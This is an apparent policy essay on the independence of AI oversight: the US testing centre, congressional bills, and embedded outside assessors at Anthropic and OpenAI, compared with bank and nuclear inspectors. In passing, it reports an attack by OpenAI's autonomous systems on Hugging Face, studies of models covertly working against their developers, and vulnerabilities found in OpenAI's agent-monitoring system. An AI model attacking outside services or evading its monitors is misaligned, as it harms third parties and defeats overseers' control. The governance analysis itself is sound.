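The centre, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes who did have influence. Lutnick signed the letter. Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, helped to reopen talks with the company, and Fall held technical meetings. The centre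 also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Amazon's role shows that limiting the influence of former company staff at the centre did little to curb companies' influence, because executives could take their concerns straight to a cabinet member. Amazon may have been right about the risk, but the officials who decided needed someone to check its claims, and the government's own testers were the obvious choice.

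The public learned one of the centre's conclusions from Anthropic, the company it had tested. Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre was under instructions not to publish, so readers had no official report to compare with this statement, and Anthropic was free to choose which findings to quote.

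Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found some that the companies did not mention or could not disclose.

### Reporting to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the government made its AI decisions.

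That month the president also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that would include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance, according to Carter (2026).

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports differ in detail, but both describe the centre's officials as answering to the White House.

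The White House's reason deserves some weight, because in June the people with test results were far from the people making the decision. Supporters of the change also think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

However, testers would report to officials with a stake in the findings. Cairncross had helped to stop the centre's public reports, and his office later asked American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the administration would politicise the centre's decisions or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests made its oversight of AI hard to trust.

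The government was also relying more on companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and called for "tremendous self-policing". Leong reported that the executives signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation (*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises, although it already employed a team that tests their models.

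None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because there is little sign that the industry set out to weaken the centre. OpenAI publicly asked for a stronger centre a week before the order to stop publishing. Its request may have been self-interested, since a technical office that cannot block a release is a more predictable overseer than a cabinet secretary who can impose export controls overnight. The main threat to the centre's independence came from politicians, whose interests sometimes matched those of one company and sometimes hurt another.

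The centre can therefore have one kind of independence without the other. Under Fall, a director with no recent ties to an AI company, it could not publish its results and had little influence on the most important decision about a model it had tested. Burns might have been too lenient towards Anthropic, but he might also have been better able to explain the test results to officials. A director with protected tenure would have been freer to disagree with officials.

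### The bills in Congress

No law sets out the centre's duties, so a president can change them or close the centre without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make it a permanent part of NIST. Transformer described two proposals in July 2026.

| | Position in 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million, including a loan | Up to $20 million | Up to $100 million |
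| Duties set in law | No | Yes | Yes, with new ones |
| Place in government | NIST | NIST, with a study of alternatives | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Requirement on developers | None | None | Must have a licensed auditor |

The House Science Committee considered the smaller bill in late June. Some members tried to add more money, but House rules capped the amount at $20 million, less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the larger bill. It had little chance of passing that year because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

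Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's purpose is economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security experience. The War Department, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, would be an awkward choice because it was in dispute with Anthropic.

Putting the centre in law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not by itself prevent what happened in 2026. If the law only listed the centre's tasks, a president could still replace its director or order it to keep its findings private. The law could protect the director by setting a fixed term and allowing dismissal only for stated reasons. It could also require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment unless a named official certified in writing that doing so would endanger security. Neither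 measure would force a developer to hand over a model.

The larger bill goes some way towards that. Private organisations would audit the developers' models, and the centre would license the auditors and oversee their work. Developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The centre would then depend for much of its information on auditors that depend on the companies that hire them.

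## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would make AI developers hire licensed auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside assessors voluntarily. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), his promise followed alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

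Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. Much also depends on the developer's own monitors and procedures, which testing only the model does not cover. Apollo thinks testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

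### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI systems. Six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

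Anthropic chose its own assessors, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the qualities an evaluator needs. By that standard, an evaluator is not independent if it holds shares in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. Accenture does not fit the standard easily, because in 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to sell services based on Anthropic's models.

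METR fits the rule better. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It relies on donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies. AI companies give it many free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models, which METR uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could withdraw them, but METR could probably afford to buy some. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

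METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
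- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

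The published terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Apollo generally asks for a market-rate fee |
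| What can the assessor see? | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams can | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and some staff |
| Who controls publication? | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions |
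| How long does it last? | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks from early December | Four months |

Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report every request, OpenAI's answer and the effect on its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

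The ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the models that Apollo had argued most needed outside scrutiny. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests fail on an unreleased model, the board committee will learn about it, but Transluce can publish results only for released models.

Apollo has agreed not to publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the company had switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as the monitor's logs to publish it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken claims by one employee, but a true account may also stay private if no record supports it.

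The rules on contact with staff make such an account less likely. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boeing similarly required employees who acted for the FAA to raise problems inside the company first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

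Altman had promised more than this, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and the value of the investigations but agreed that the terms fell short. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

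Payment is a separate concern from access. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo charges market rates because evaluators should earn a fair return, as they do in established industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. These rules address payment for a favorable report, but not the incentive to please a company in the hope of another contract.

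Outside assessors also need to consider that criminals could exploit a flaw before the developer fixes it. In September OpenAI set out principles for assessors that include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw but harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety case is weak, because nobody can exploit that finding in the same way.

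No law obliges either company to keep its assessors. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire automatically, and OpenAI and Transluce have agreed only that they intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### What the assessors have published

The first major result from the new access at Anthropic was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. NPR reported that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies were to using AI to build more powerful models without human help.

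METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

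The redactions qualify the headline claim of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. Anthropic did not suppress METR's conclusions, but readers cannot check how well the evidence supports them. This matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might have interpreted it differently. Anthropic's reason may be sincere, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. But a government deciding whether to slow that research down would want those facts most.

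METR had published critical work about both companies before it had this degree of access. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents after spending three weeks attacking it.

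These findings are some evidence of independence, since an assessor that wanted only to please its hosts would have avoided them. The May review is better evidence because companies often welcome reports of technical flaws, whereas the review challenged a public argument that Anthropic had made about its own safety.

The four pilots at OpenAI are too recent to judge. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, so its report cannot appear before 2027. Apollo plans two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion.

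### Bank examiners and deference

Amodei's essay cited banking as a precedent, and Anthropic has compared METR's team with resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the banks they supervise. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York keeps teams of examiners at several of the largest American banking groups. The examiners read internal reports, attend meetings and question managers throughout the year.

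Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss problems there. In 2012 about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worked at JPMorgan Chase, according to reports at the time. None had a desk in the investment office whose "London Whale" trades lost the bank more than $6 billion. The assessors at OpenAI face a similar risk, because the company has agreed the scope of each assessment in advance.

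Examiners may also hesitate to act on what they see. In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's report described excessive deference to the banks, which made supervisors less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. Staff feared speaking out and delayed important decisions until they reached consensus. One supervisor told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

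Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, and the New York Fed recruited a new group of specialists. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, who joined in October 2011 and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no company-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the Fed's guidance. Her managers disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The Fed fired her in May 2012.

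Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. Some concerned a deal from which Goldman stood to earn about $40 million for helping the Spanish bank Santander improve its capital position on paper. The senior Fed official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady" and prepared his team to challenge it, but they raised their main question only mildly when they met Goldman's executives. Afterwards one examiner suggested reassuring Goldman that their curiosity was not criticism, to avoid discouraging it from disclosing such deals in future.

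The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had fired Segarra entirely because of her performance and that it encouraged examiners to speak up. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true. The excerpts cover a small part of the recordings, which come from one bank and one examiner in dispute with her employer. Still, the tapes include the examiner's worry about Goldman's future disclosures, which fits what Beim had found across the organisation two years earlier.

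### Entry by right and entry by invitation

Bank examiners deferred to banks despite having considerable legal power over them. Federal law lets them examine a bank without its consent, and obstructing them is a crime. Banks do not choose their examiners and cannot end an examination. Large banks pay for much of their supervision, but regulators set the fees. A dissatisfied regulator can order changes, as the Federal Reserve did in 2018 when it barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its controls.

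METR entered Anthropic by invitation and cannot order it to do anything. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority Anthropic could not revoke, and too few staff to be a real check. He finds the comparison with bank supervision so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. That suggestion goes too far, because Anthropic has since let METR publish conclusions that alarmed people in the field. But he is right that METR lacks authority. If examiners with legal powers worried about losing Goldman's cooperation, assessors who depend entirely on a company's consent have more reason to worry.

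The AI assessors have an advantage over bank examiners because they can publish their findings. American law keeps bank examiners' findings confidential, and the public learned about the Goldman meeting only because Segarra recorded it. An assessor who can tell investors, customers and legislators about a problem has some influence even without legal power, as long as the company doesn't redact the main point.

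American nuclear power plants come closer to what Altman promised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. Its rules have long required plant owners to give inspectors immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and safety checks. Owners must also provide office space, and their staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. At OpenAI, the assessor must alert the company before talking to an unapproved employee.

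The commission has also generally limited inspectors to seven years at one plant, so that familiarity with the staff does not weaken their judgement. METR, which first evaluated one of Anthropic's models in 2023, could rotate its people between Anthropic and OpenAI. But because the companies compete, each would want assurance that assessors would not pass its secrets to the other. Beim's interviewee saw capture within three weeks, so rotation every few years would not be enough by itself.

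Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law giving assessors a right of entry would remove the main weakness of the present arrangement. It would also raise the already disputed question of who should choose the assessors.

### The assessors' ties to the companies

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for ties to those companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

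One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who formerly headed AI safety at the US government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under accountants' independence rules, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

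METR says it takes no money from the companies, and its spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and people who have worked at leading companies are well suited to judging their models.

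The point about Christiano's timing is a good answer for the Hugging Face investigation, but a less complete one now that METR is assessing OpenAI's largest training run. METR should keep the investigator off that work if it has not already done so. METR's defence is strongest on money, but shared offices, friendships and marriages are the kind of ties Kwak had in mind when he wrote about cultural capture.

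If the two complaints about METR are right, its staff's friendships at the companies would make them too lenient, and their belief that AI may destroy humanity would make them too alarmed. METR's May review is evidence against leniency, because METR faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Readers could judge whether METR is too alarmed only from the underlying evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the November assessment.

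Other candidates also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, which would hand each company's secrets to its competitors. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems, but for paying clients. Anthropic could instead show the unredacted evidence to a second assessor with different funders and a different view of the risks, and let that assessor publish whether it agrees with METR.
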